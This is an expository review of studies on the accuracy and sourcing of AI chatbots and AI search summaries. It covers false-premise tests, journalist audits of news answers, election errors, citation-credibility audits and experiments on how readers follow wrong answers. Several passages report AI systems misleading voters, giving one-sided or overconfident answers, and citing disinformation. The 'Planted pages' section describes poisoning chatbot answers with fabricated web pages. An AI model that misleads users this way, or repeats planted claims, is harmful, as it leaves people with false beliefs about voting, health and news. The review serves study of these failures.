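A false premise is a wrong assumption built into the user's question. To test how models handle false premises, Suzgun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash change one fact in each of 100 English questions drawn from four days of news. They also added a sixth answer option, such as "None of the above". The four models tested scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from those days, but between 19% and 70% on the altered ones.

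One altered question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. His father, the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson, had died, but the son was alive. The options included "Jesse Louis Burns", the father's name at birth, and "Jesse Louis Jackson", the name the father took after his stepfather adopted him. The intended answer was "None of the above". GPT-5 looked up the son, wrote that his birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., and chose "Jesse Louis Jackson".

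GPT-5's statement about the name was true, but it failed to mention that the man was alive, so a user who had confused father and son would still be confused. A better reply would explain that the father, born Jesse Louis Burns, had died. But a model that reasoned this way and chose "Jesse Louis Burns" would also have lost the point, because the answer key gives credit only for declining.

This scoring matters for the study's most surprising result, which is that the model best at noticing false premises was not the most accurate.

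| Model | Noticed the false premise | Chose the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On at least 32 of the 100 questions, Claude identified the false premise but still lost the point. Some of these were probably real failures, in which it went on to choose a wrong option. Others may have been sensible attempts to answer the question the user meant to ask. Grok chose the intended answer at least 11 times without pointing out the false premise, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute to its strong search. The first column may matter more to a user, since a warning about the premise is useful even when the rest of the reply is wrong.

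The ordinary questions had no option for declining, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would reject a sound question. A model that always chose the last option would apparently get a perfect score on the altered set. The researchers treat the results as a probe of the models' limits, not an estimate of everyday error rates. Even so, GPT-5 scored 19%, barely above the 17% that random guessing would give, and it accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

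A premise can also become false when the world changes. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests questions that depend on such a change without mentioning it, such as a request to recommend a senator when one of the candidates has left office. AI agents could find the change when asked about it directly, but did not always look for it when answering these questions.

### When journalists grade the whole answer

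A multiple-choice test checks one fact, but a system answering a real question also has to choose sources, give context and separate fact from opinion. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists grade whole answers. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

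The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeats both figures. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* adds that 20% had major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% figure is the one to compare with an accuracy score, because an answer with a misleading citation can count towards the 45% even if every fact in it is right.

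The difference matters most for Gemini. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. A few months later, newer Gemini models took first and third place in the February test, which did not score sourcing. The EBU and BBC toolkit, a companion guide to errors in news answers, also covers problems such as an overconfident tone and refusals to answer legitimate questions.

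The study followed a first round of research that the BBC published in February 2025. Suzgun and colleagues cite the first round's figure of 51% for answers with significant issues. The BBC's results improved somewhat between the rounds, but comparing 51% directly with the second round's 45% would be misleading because the second round added many more broadcasters and languages. The EBU said in its press release (2025) that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the October 2025 figures. Broadcasters have a stake in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

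*NewsBench* (2026) more recently tested the models available in May 2026 on 3,135 prompts. It found that 91.1% of GPT-5.5's answers passed its factual accuracy test, compared with 57.1% of Grok 4.3's. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best sources but was not the most accurate. In the February test, Grok 4 had beaten GPT-5 by ten points. Both companies released new models between the two tests, but it is unclear how much each model changed, because *NewsBench* checks the claims in written answers and the February test asked models to choose among five options.

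### Election questions in October 2026

The newest results, from the weeks before the American midterm elections, come from a study of seven chatbots and AI search products. McQue (2026) reported on it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

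In a harder test, The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every American county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). In more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly written by AI.

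The February classification has no separate category for that cause. It treats the BBC's version as correct and classifies errors by whether the model found it. A voter guide can be wrong even when the search finds a page on the right subject and the model copies it accurately. Better retrieval would help here only if it also assessed whether pages are reliable.

### How people do with ordinary search

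A score of 95% would be easier to interpret if people had answered the same questions with a search engine. Suzgun and colleagues wanted this comparison but could not organise it in time, because the questions had to be answered the same day. None of the other accuracy tests described here compared a commercial system with a fair sample of people using ordinary search on the same questions. We therefore don't know whether a typical reader with ten search results and a few minutes would answer questions about the day's news more accurately than a chatbot.

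The closest experiments compare how well people do with and without AI help. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people a medical question, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. Some searched with ten ordinary links. Others also saw an AI Overview that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and fewer of them answered correctly. The experiment provides a baseline for ordinary search and shows the harm done by a wrong answer, but it doesn't measure how often real AI Overviews are wrong.

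*Althea* (2026) compared people who looked up claims themselves with people who used a chatbot built for fact-checking. In the second of two rounds, those who searched for themselves judged 77.1% of claims correctly. The two chatbot groups judged about 58% correctly, down from the first round, and a control group judged 49.3% correctly. Those who searched for themselves were also the most confident.

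## Auditing which sources the systems favour

Many of the errors in the October voter guides came from inaccurate websites, so it matters what kinds of website these systems tend to cite. Researchers study this by auditing thousands of answers. They choose a set of queries, collect the pages a system cites over repeated runs, sort the websites into types, and compare the mix with a baseline, such as Google's ordinary results for the same queries.

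An audit's results depend on its choice of queries, because the sources cited vary by subject. In the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026, social media and video platforms supplied 11% of the citations for health searches and 29% for beauty and fashion. Repeated runs also matter, because the citations change over time. When the same query produced an AI Overview on two different days, the two sets of cited pages had an average similarity of only 0.16.

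Auditors usually classify websites by looking them up in a database such as Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which rates more than 9,200 media sources for factual reporting and political leaning. Most cited websites are not media outlets, however, and Aral and colleagues found MBFC ratings for only 18.7% of the websites cited in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. Their findings on credibility and political slant therefore cover about a fifth of the sources.

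### What to compare the citations with

A system can look biased compared with one baseline and neutral compared with another. Suppose, for example, that 20% of the pages a system cites for medical questions are forum posts.

| Baseline | Forum posts in the baseline | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary results for the same questions | 40% | It avoids forums |
| All the pages the system retrieved | 20% | It is neutral |
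| The mix a panel of doctors would choose | 5% | It favours forums |

Comparing a system's citations with ordinary search results shows how the sources change for someone who used to read those results, but Google's ranking also favours some sources over others. Comparing the citations with the pages the system retrieved isolates the model's choice among those pages. This comparison leaves out any bias in the search itself, and companies rarely disclose the full list of retrieved pages. Only a comparison with an ideal mix of sources can show what a system ought to cite, and people must first agree on that mix.

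None of these comparisons shows why a system cites some sources more than others. A newspaper may be missing from the citations only because it blocks AI companies, and a well-known brand may appear often because its pages rank highly.

### More credible or less credible than ordinary results?

The two largest audits of AI Overviews produced conflicting results about the credibility of the websites cited. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility websites and more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average, scoring 0.732 on their 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.611 for those on the first page of results.

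| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | About 12,000 from fixed collections of real searches | 55,393 trending searches |
| Dates | Autumn 2024 and late August to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |
| Location | 243 countries | United States |
| Ratings | MBFC, reduced to high and low credibility | PC1, a continuous score that combines several sets of ratings |
| Share of AI Overview sources with a rating | 18.7% | 60.4% |

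Xu and colleagues suggest the rating scale as an explanation. Aral and colleagues merged MBFC's medium and low tiers, leaving only two classes, so an excellent newspaper and a mediocre one can get the same rating. But the scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Xu and colleagues scored their own data with MBFC's ratings for factual reporting, AI Overviews still scored higher, by 0.106, compared with 0.133 when they used PC1 on the same links.

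The advantage seems to depend more on which websites are rated than on the rating scale. Xu and colleagues also tried two other sets of ratings, and the advantage shrank to 0.013 with one and disappeared with the other. But PC1 also showed a gap of less than 0.01 on the links that each of these sets covered, so the drop came from comparing different websites. The two sets probably leave out the big social platforms, which made up half of the links on the first page but only 14% of the citations in AI Overviews. Facebook scores 0.407 on PC1, compared with 0.859 for the New York Times, so many Facebook links lower the first page's average.

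The result also depends on how many ordinary results are compared. The top ordinary result was more credible than the AI Overview's sources (0.777 to 0.740), and so were the top three. The top five were about equal, and AI Overviews were more credible only when the comparison included ten links or more. The full first page had about 32 links. Aral and colleagues collected their results through SerpApi, a commercial service. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same service and got nine or ten ordinary results per query. If Aral and colleagues also compared AI Overviews with about ten links, their baseline probably contained far fewer social media posts.

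The two studies also used different queries and ran at different times. Trending searches, half of them about sport, may attract more social media posts than the older questions in fixed collections, and Google changed the model behind AI Overviews between the studies. Separating these causes would require running the same queries in both periods with the same ratings. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI Overviews cite better sources than the first page of results as a whole, but no better than the top few links, which people are most likely to open.

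In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) compared four chatbots using 100 claims from fact-checking articles on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. The researchers left out websites without a rating.

| System | Credible citations | Low-credibility citations | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
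|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

The last column shows how citing many pages raises the risk of including a disinformation site. Only about one in 50 of GPT-5's rated citations had low credibility, but it cited 20 sources per conversation, and roughly one conversation in seven included such a site. GPT-5 did much better in its slower "thinking" mode, where 85.8% of citations were credible, compared with 69.8% without it. That gap was about as large as the one between the best and worst systems in the table.

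### Large sites, small sites and forums

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites than ordinary results did, and less often to little-known ones. They warn that this could concentrate traffic among a few publishers. Xu and colleagues, however, found that citations in AI Overviews were less concentrated among a few websites than links in ordinary results were. The five most cited websites received 20% of the citations in AI Overviews, while the five most common websites on the first page of ordinary results received 47% of the links.

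Both findings could be true, because they are based on different measures. A system that divides its citations evenly among 1,000 famous websites has low concentration but never links to a small site. The social platforms also affect this comparison, since they fill so much of the first page in Xu and colleagues' data.

Huang and colleagues compared systems more directly, using 11,000 old Google queries spread evenly over 11 subjects. The 100 websites that Google's AI Overviews cited most overlapped by 68% with the 100 most common in ordinary Google results. For GPT-4o mini with web search, the overlap was only 25%. GPT-4o mini took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for both AI Overviews and ordinary results. It took 0.1% from social media and forums, compared with 8.5% for AI Overviews and 13.4% for ordinary results. Huang and colleagues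 call this an "answer bubble", in which people who ask the same question on different systems get information from different places without knowing it. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so its choice of sources may not match that of ChatGPT today.

A citation also doesn't show how much a page contributed to the answer. Huang and colleagues split the answers to a sample of 1,100 queries per system into claims and estimated how many claims each cited page supported. In AI Overviews, forum and social media pages supported a share of the claims 22 percentage points below the average for sources cited in the same answer. They conclude that the links suggest a wider range of sources than the text reflects.

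The size of that gap is doubtful, because the method favours long pages. The researchers cut each page into passages and counted only the one that best matched a claim, so a long page had more chances to match. By this measure, pages under 200 words fell about 22 points below average in a test sample of AI Overviews. When the researchers averaged over all of a page's passages instead, the shortfall was about 1 point. Forum posts are often short, so part of their gap may have the same cause.

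The text of an AI Overview also varies less in meaning from sentence to sentence than the snippets on a results page do. Aral and colleagues found this on every subject they studied, even after a program had rewritten both kinds of text in the same style. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since a summary should stay on one question and repeat itself less than ten pages on the same subject would. Even so, a reader who sees only the summary gets a narrower range of material.

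### Political slant

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning websites, and more right-leaning and centrist ones, than Google's ordinary search results. The ordinary results may themselves lean one way. If they lean left, the shift could bring AI Overviews closer to an even balance or make them lean right.

A measured slant can also depend on technical details of the test. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic public service that used Google's Gemini models to answer questions about the European Union. They tested it ahead of a referendum, scheduled for 29 August 2026, on whether to resume talks about joining the EU. They measured slant using a national survey of who reads each news outlet, with the Icelandic population as the baseline.

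With open web search, the service cited outlets whose readers were further to the right than the population, by 0.17 on a scale where 0 means no difference. In 287 answers, it never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Within a few days of that run, the researchers put the same questions to the same kind of model with nearly the same instructions, but had it return its citations as a structured list. The slant disappeared, and the model cited RÚV 50 times. The 0.17 figure is based on only 153 citations of nine outlets, so chance may have played a part. Even so, the findings from an audit of one version of a product may not apply to another version that uses the same model.

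### Pages written by AI

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-written pages among the sources of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They typed 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into each system's website and collected 26,266 different pages. They could extract the text of 19,154 pages, and the detection program Pangram labelled 16% of these as AI-written.

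Copilot had the highest share of AI-written pages among those it cited, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. Most of the AI-written pages came from obscure websites, and the 25 most cited websites accounted for only 2.9% of them.

The researchers first tested Pangram on texts of known origin. It correctly classified 200 texts that people had written before 2022 and 200 that current models had written for the test, but it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If all 105 were really AI-written and Pangram never flags human writing, the correction for a judge's errors described earlier raises the estimated share from 16% to about 23%. If Pangram also wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages, the estimate is about 17%. The 16% is therefore more likely to be too low than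 too high, unless Pangram wrongly flags human writing much more often on today's web pages than in the older texts.

A figure of 16% can't show that the systems favour AI-written pages, because the web contains many of them and the study had no baseline for comparison. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for AI Overviews in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, using questions about subjects such as health and money. AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for search ranking. Most of the difference came from cited pages outside the retrieved results, which suggests that ordinary ranking was not the main reason AI Overviews cited them.

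An AI-written page is not necessarily a bad source. Pangram also flagged pages on a United Nations website and in PubMed Central, an American government archive of medical papers. The more practical problem is that readers usually can't tell which pages AI wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand, and none disclosed the use of AI.

### One-sided answers

An answer can cite respectable pages and still give only one side of an argument. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this with debate questions whose wording leaned towards one side. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral towards the view implied in the question. An answer was *one-sided* if it had no statements for that view or none against it. It was *overconfident* if it was one-sided and also scored 5 out of 5 for confident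 language. The confidence scores correlated fairly well (0.72) with those of two human raters on 100 answers.

The researchers tested the ordinary search and deep research modes of several products. Deep research made answers less overconfident, but most remained one-sided, at 54.7% for GPT-5, 63.1% for You.com and 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. These figures are for 2025 products and may not hold for later versions.

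The measure is crude. Suppose someone asks why a town should ban bicycles from its footbridge. An answer with nine reasons for a ban and one against counts as balanced, while an answer with ten reasons for it counts as one-sided. The second answer does what the user asked, although an undecided user would probably want the other side too. Where the evidence clearly points one way, a system would also score better by inventing a controversy.

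Reviewers of the Icelandic service often objected to opinion pieces among the cited pages. Rating each source separately would not show whether the whole answer is balanced, and Einarsson and colleagues recommend that future reviews judge this too.

### Planted pages

These systems read the open web, so people can influence their answers by publishing web pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that promote AI-written lists of the best products in their field, with their own in first place. Einarsson and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a journalist put an invented claim on a personal web page in 2026, and within a day well-known AI assistants were repeating it as fact.

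Governments and their allies may do the same on a larger scale. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined a network linked to the Kremlin. The network published millions of articles a year that few people read, apparently so that machines would collect them. Leading chatbots repeated its claims in a third of the tested responses.

Vykopal and colleagues also found such pages when they asked the four systems about false claims from Russian disinformation campaigns. The systems cited about 130 disinformation pages in total, three-quarters of them from Russian propaganda outlets, but low-credibility websites made up only 1.5% to 4.6% of each system's rated citations on the subject. NewsGuard's figure is a share of answers, not of citations, and one bad page can be enough to make an answer wrong even if it also cites a dozen good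 ones. A citation also doesn't prove that the answer endorsed the page, since a chatbot may link to propaganda to refute it.

Later research, which Einarsson and colleagues also cite, attributes these citations more to gaps in reliable coverage than to the volume of propaganda. A planted page may be the only one that seems to answer an obscure question. If so, blocking known propaganda sites would leave the gap for another such site to fill. Small languages have more of these gaps, which is one reason the Icelandic researchers were worried about the referendum.

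### Approved sources or the open web

A more drastic defence is to limit the system to pages that someone has already approved. Einarsson and colleagues tested this by having the Icelandic service answer 287 questions twice, once using only its archive of about 670 articles written by experts and checked by editors, and once searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

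| | Approved archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Reasons available for flagging a source | Outdated | Untrustworthy or irrelevant |

The 6% and 35% are not directly comparable, because reviewers assumed that archive articles were trustworthy and checked only whether they were out of date. The flags were also mostly one person's judgement. But the 35% is a problem in itself. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness, and reviewers objected most often to partisan outlets and opinion pieces.

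Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% said there was not enough information. When the archive covered the question, its answers were slightly better than those from the web. Reviewers considered 87% of them publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for the web. The archive dated from 2011 to 2013, so a current one would have answered more questions about the 2026 debate.

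By a rough estimate from the paper's combined figures, web search would answer about 61 of 100 questions without a flagged source and another 31 with one, while the archive would answer about 49. Web search therefore answered more questions than this outdated archive even if answers with flagged sources are excluded. But users can't tell the 61 from the 31, because answers with flagged sources read about as well and stayed on the subject about as often as the others.

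Asking the model to prefer good sources helped only a little. The instructions for web search already told it to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites, and included a list of trusted websites. In a separate test, adding the list raised the share of citations to listed websites from 12% to 21%. An unlisted website may still be reliable, so the test shows only that the model mostly ignored the list. A service that wants to exclude unlisted websites has to block them in its search software.

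A strict list also gives power to whoever maintains it. Einarsson and colleagues think this power would put a public body in an uncomfortable position, particularly before a vote, because deciding which sources citizens may see is close to editorial control. They suggest that users could choose for themselves which websites a system may use to answer a question, though few mainstream systems offer this.

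## How people judge answers and how many errors they catch

No list of approved websites will keep out every error, so readers have to catch some themselves. Suppose a reader sees 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and accepts 85 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The reader has judged 87 answers correctly (85 accepted and 2 rejected) but has caught only 2 of the 10 errors. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have judged 90 correctly and caught no errors.

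| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| This reader | 85 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 87 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 |
| A more suspicious reader | 79 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 87 |

The suspicious reader also scores 87, but catches four times as many errors as the first reader and rejects 11 right answers. The score also depends on how often the system is wrong. If half of the 100 answers were wrong and the first reader accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, the score would drop from 87 to 57. Studies therefore need to report both the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. For the first reader these are 94% and 80%, and the small gap shows how poorly the reader tells right answers from wrong ones.

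### What people say and what they do

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2025, all of whom used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. The 94.7% covers everyone between never and always, so it would include both a person who checks one answer in fifty and a person who checks nearly all of them.

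On a scale from 1 to 5, survey respondents' average agreement was 3.41 with the statement that they often double-checked answers and 3.10 with the statement that they assumed answers were accurate unless proven otherwise. Their most common ways of checking were looking up more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other internet users had written. As their reasons for checking, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure for their own sake, 52.2% said they wanted to be sure before telling others, and 38.9% said the subject was important.

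Over 95% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy, and 19% were not aware of receiving any false answers in the past 30 days. Some of that 19% may have received none, and others may have missed the errors, but a survey can't measure how many are in each group.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI systems and judge their accuracy, and logged when the students hovered over or clicked on a reference. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated poorly.

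Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, and the log misses some kinds of checking. It would not show that a student had read a website's name without moving the mouse, or already knew the answer to one of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. It is also unclear from the main text whether the rates are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so if students clicked on 12% of references, they opened about one page per answer, which may be enough for a simple question, whereas if they clicked in 12% of answers, they rarely opened a page.

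The survey and the observation are compatible, because people can check some answers, mostly by searching elsewhere, and still not click most links. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said they clicked on sources but skipped them when in a rush, because checking was extra work.

### Do fewer clicks mean less checking?

The field experiment that found the 38% drop in clicks, mentioned at the start, followed far more people during their ordinary searches. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. A second group saw Google as usual. A third group got AI Mode for every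 search, but so many of them left the study or got around AI Mode that the researchers treat those results as exploratory. Over 95% of people in the two main groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

People made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search when Google showed an AI Overview and 0.61 when the extension removed it. They clicked on no outside website in 72% of searches with the AI Overview and 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches where Google had no AI Overview to show, which is good evidence that the AI Overviews caused the difference. Clicks fell only when the AI Overview was at the top of the page, which it was more than 80% of the time, but searches where it appeared lower down may differ in other ways. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen revise the figures slightly, to a 39.8% drop in clicks and a 34.5% rise in searches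 without a click.

People who click fewer links are not necessarily checking less. Someone who wants to know the length of a bridge and sees only a list of links may have to open one to find out. If an AI Overview gives the length, they no longer need that click. Losing it doesn't reduce checking, which means opening a page to see whether it agrees with an answer one already has. The experiment recorded clicks but not the reasons for them, so the click counts alone can't show whether people checked less.

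Few people in the experiment can have been checking answers by opening pages. In 72% of searches with an AI Overview, participants opened no outside website from the results. Links inside AI Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks, according to the ProMarket article. It doesn't define "all clicks", but a rough calculation from the April figures gives between 3 and 13 clicks on cited pages for every 100 AI Overviews. Some participants may have compared the answer with the short excerpts in the ordinary results without clicking. But a reader who doesn't open the cited pages is unlikely to notice the 11% of claims that, by Xu and colleagues' count, those pages don't support.

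People who clicked through to a website stayed about as long, and left straight away about as often, with or without AI Overviews. If most of the clicks people still made with AI Overviews had been quick checks of a single fact, those visits would probably have been shorter, so this hints that they were mostly ordinary reading. Removing AI Overviews also made no difference to how people rated the results or how easily they found information. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people can't take into account errors they haven't noticed. The experiment did not test which group ended up with more right answers.

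### The cues people use instead

Readers who don't open the links have to judge by the answer itself. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out, thinking aloud as they worked.

For factual questions, the students usually trusted an answer that cited a link, regardless of which website it led to, especially if the answer seemed plausible. The researchers suggest that students learned this from academic papers, where a citation normally supports the sentence next to it, so other people may be less trusting.

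One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and said that addresses ending in ".org.uk" were usually more legitimate. The student opened such a link and assumed it was reliable because it came from a National Health Service trust. The student noticed that the website described a way of talking to people in distress, with "Sage and Thyme" as a memory aid, only when the interviewer asked what it was about. The student still thought the answer was correct, because it seemed logical that thyme might cause excessive bleeding or bruising, but then began to wonder whether it was true.

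Checking whether an answer is plausible is a sensible first test, but it only works if the reader knows roughly what the answer should be. A reader with a general idea of footbridges will reject a length of 21 kilometres, but won't notice if the answer is 221 metres instead of 212. Language models tend to make small, plausible errors like this because they write what usually appears in such a sentence.

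Engineering students described similar habits in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026). The researchers asked 63 final-year students how they recognised false output and got 96 usable comments. In just over half of the comments, students described judging the answer itself, most often as illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Others became suspicious when an answer was too general, explained something simple at great length or gave no sources. The remaining 46% of comments described some kind of verification.

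These students knew that fluent answers could mislead them. One had received code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, that looked correct but didn't work. Anyone can test code by running it, but readers can't check a sentence about a medicine that way, and those who know little about the subject have to judge it mainly by its tone and links.

About 30% of the comments on verification described going back to the same model, for example by asking the question again or asking how confident it was. Asking again can expose an error, because if the model gives a different date each time, at least one of the dates is wrong. But a date that stays the same isn't necessarily right, since the model may be repeating an error from memory or from the same bad page. Asking for a source afterwards may not expose an error either, because the model can find a page that agrees with what it has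 already written.

The other 70% of these comments described using something outside the model, such as a textbook, the lecturer's slides or a web search. Seymour and colleagues note that a web search may be less independent than it seems, since their students often used the same search engines that they believed Copilot had used. However, Copilot searches with Bing, and Grossman and colleagues found little overlap between Bing's and Google's results, so a Google search will often turn up different pages. Those pages may still contain the same mistake if one copied it from another.

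People's accounts of their methods are also biased. The engineering students could describe only the errors they had noticed, so their comments show which cues sometimes work, but not how often the students missed an error. Measuring this requires an experiment in which the researchers control which answers are wrong.

### When the chatbot is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 people in total. The experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

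Participants typed their own answer to each puzzle and could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, shown beside it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It was wrong about half the time, and participants were free to ignore its answers.

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they caught about one error in five. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, counting puzzles on which they didn't consult it. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77% compared with 65%, and their confidence did not reliably fall as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

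In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some people received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct solution, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
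| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

With only 30 seconds, people followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, although chance could explain the difference between the two conditions. Reward and feedback raised the share of errors that people caught from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong answers.

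Shaw and Nave tested reward and feedback only in combination, so it is unclear which of them helped. Feedback is harder to reproduce outside a laboratory than reward. Participants learned from it within a few minutes that the chatbot was unreliable, whereas someone who reads a wrong AI Overview may never find out that it was wrong.

People who reject a wrong answer do not always find the right one. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

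### Who catches more errors

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of whether people followed a wrong answer or corrected it. In the combined data, a person whose trust was one standard deviation higher had more than four times the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test, or who reported enjoying mental effort, corrected more errors. These two patterns were less stable, and neither measure clearly predicted who followed the chatbot in the second experiment. All of these findings are correlations, so they don't show that making people less trusting would help them catch errors. It might just make them reject more answers, including right ones.

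### Is following the chatbot a failure of judgement?

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour *cognitive surrender*, meaning adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately using a tool such as a calculator. But they measured it by whether people gave the chatbot's wrong answer, not by how hard people thought. Because the wrong answer was the tempting one, someone could work on the puzzle, arrive at 10 cents, see the chatbot agree and still be counted as having surrendered.

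Compared with the control group, people with access to the chatbot were 14 points less accurate on the puzzles where it was wrong, and they consulted it on 53% of those. If access made no difference when people didn't consult it, consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points. So in roughly a third of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would otherwise have answered correctly. In most of the other cases, they would have been wrong anyway.

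Following the chatbot was also reasonable on average. People who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for those who didn't, even though it was wrong half the time. If people had used it in the same way at other levels of accuracy, it would have lowered their scores only if it had been right less than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The narrower problem in their experiments was that people followed wrong answers nearly as readily as right ones.

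These results may not apply directly to cited answers, because the questions were logic puzzles rather than questions of fact and the chatbot gave explanations instead of links. The researchers also told online participants not to use outside help, which ruled out the checks that people in the survey reported most often. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a humanlike manner makes people give in more easily.

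### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

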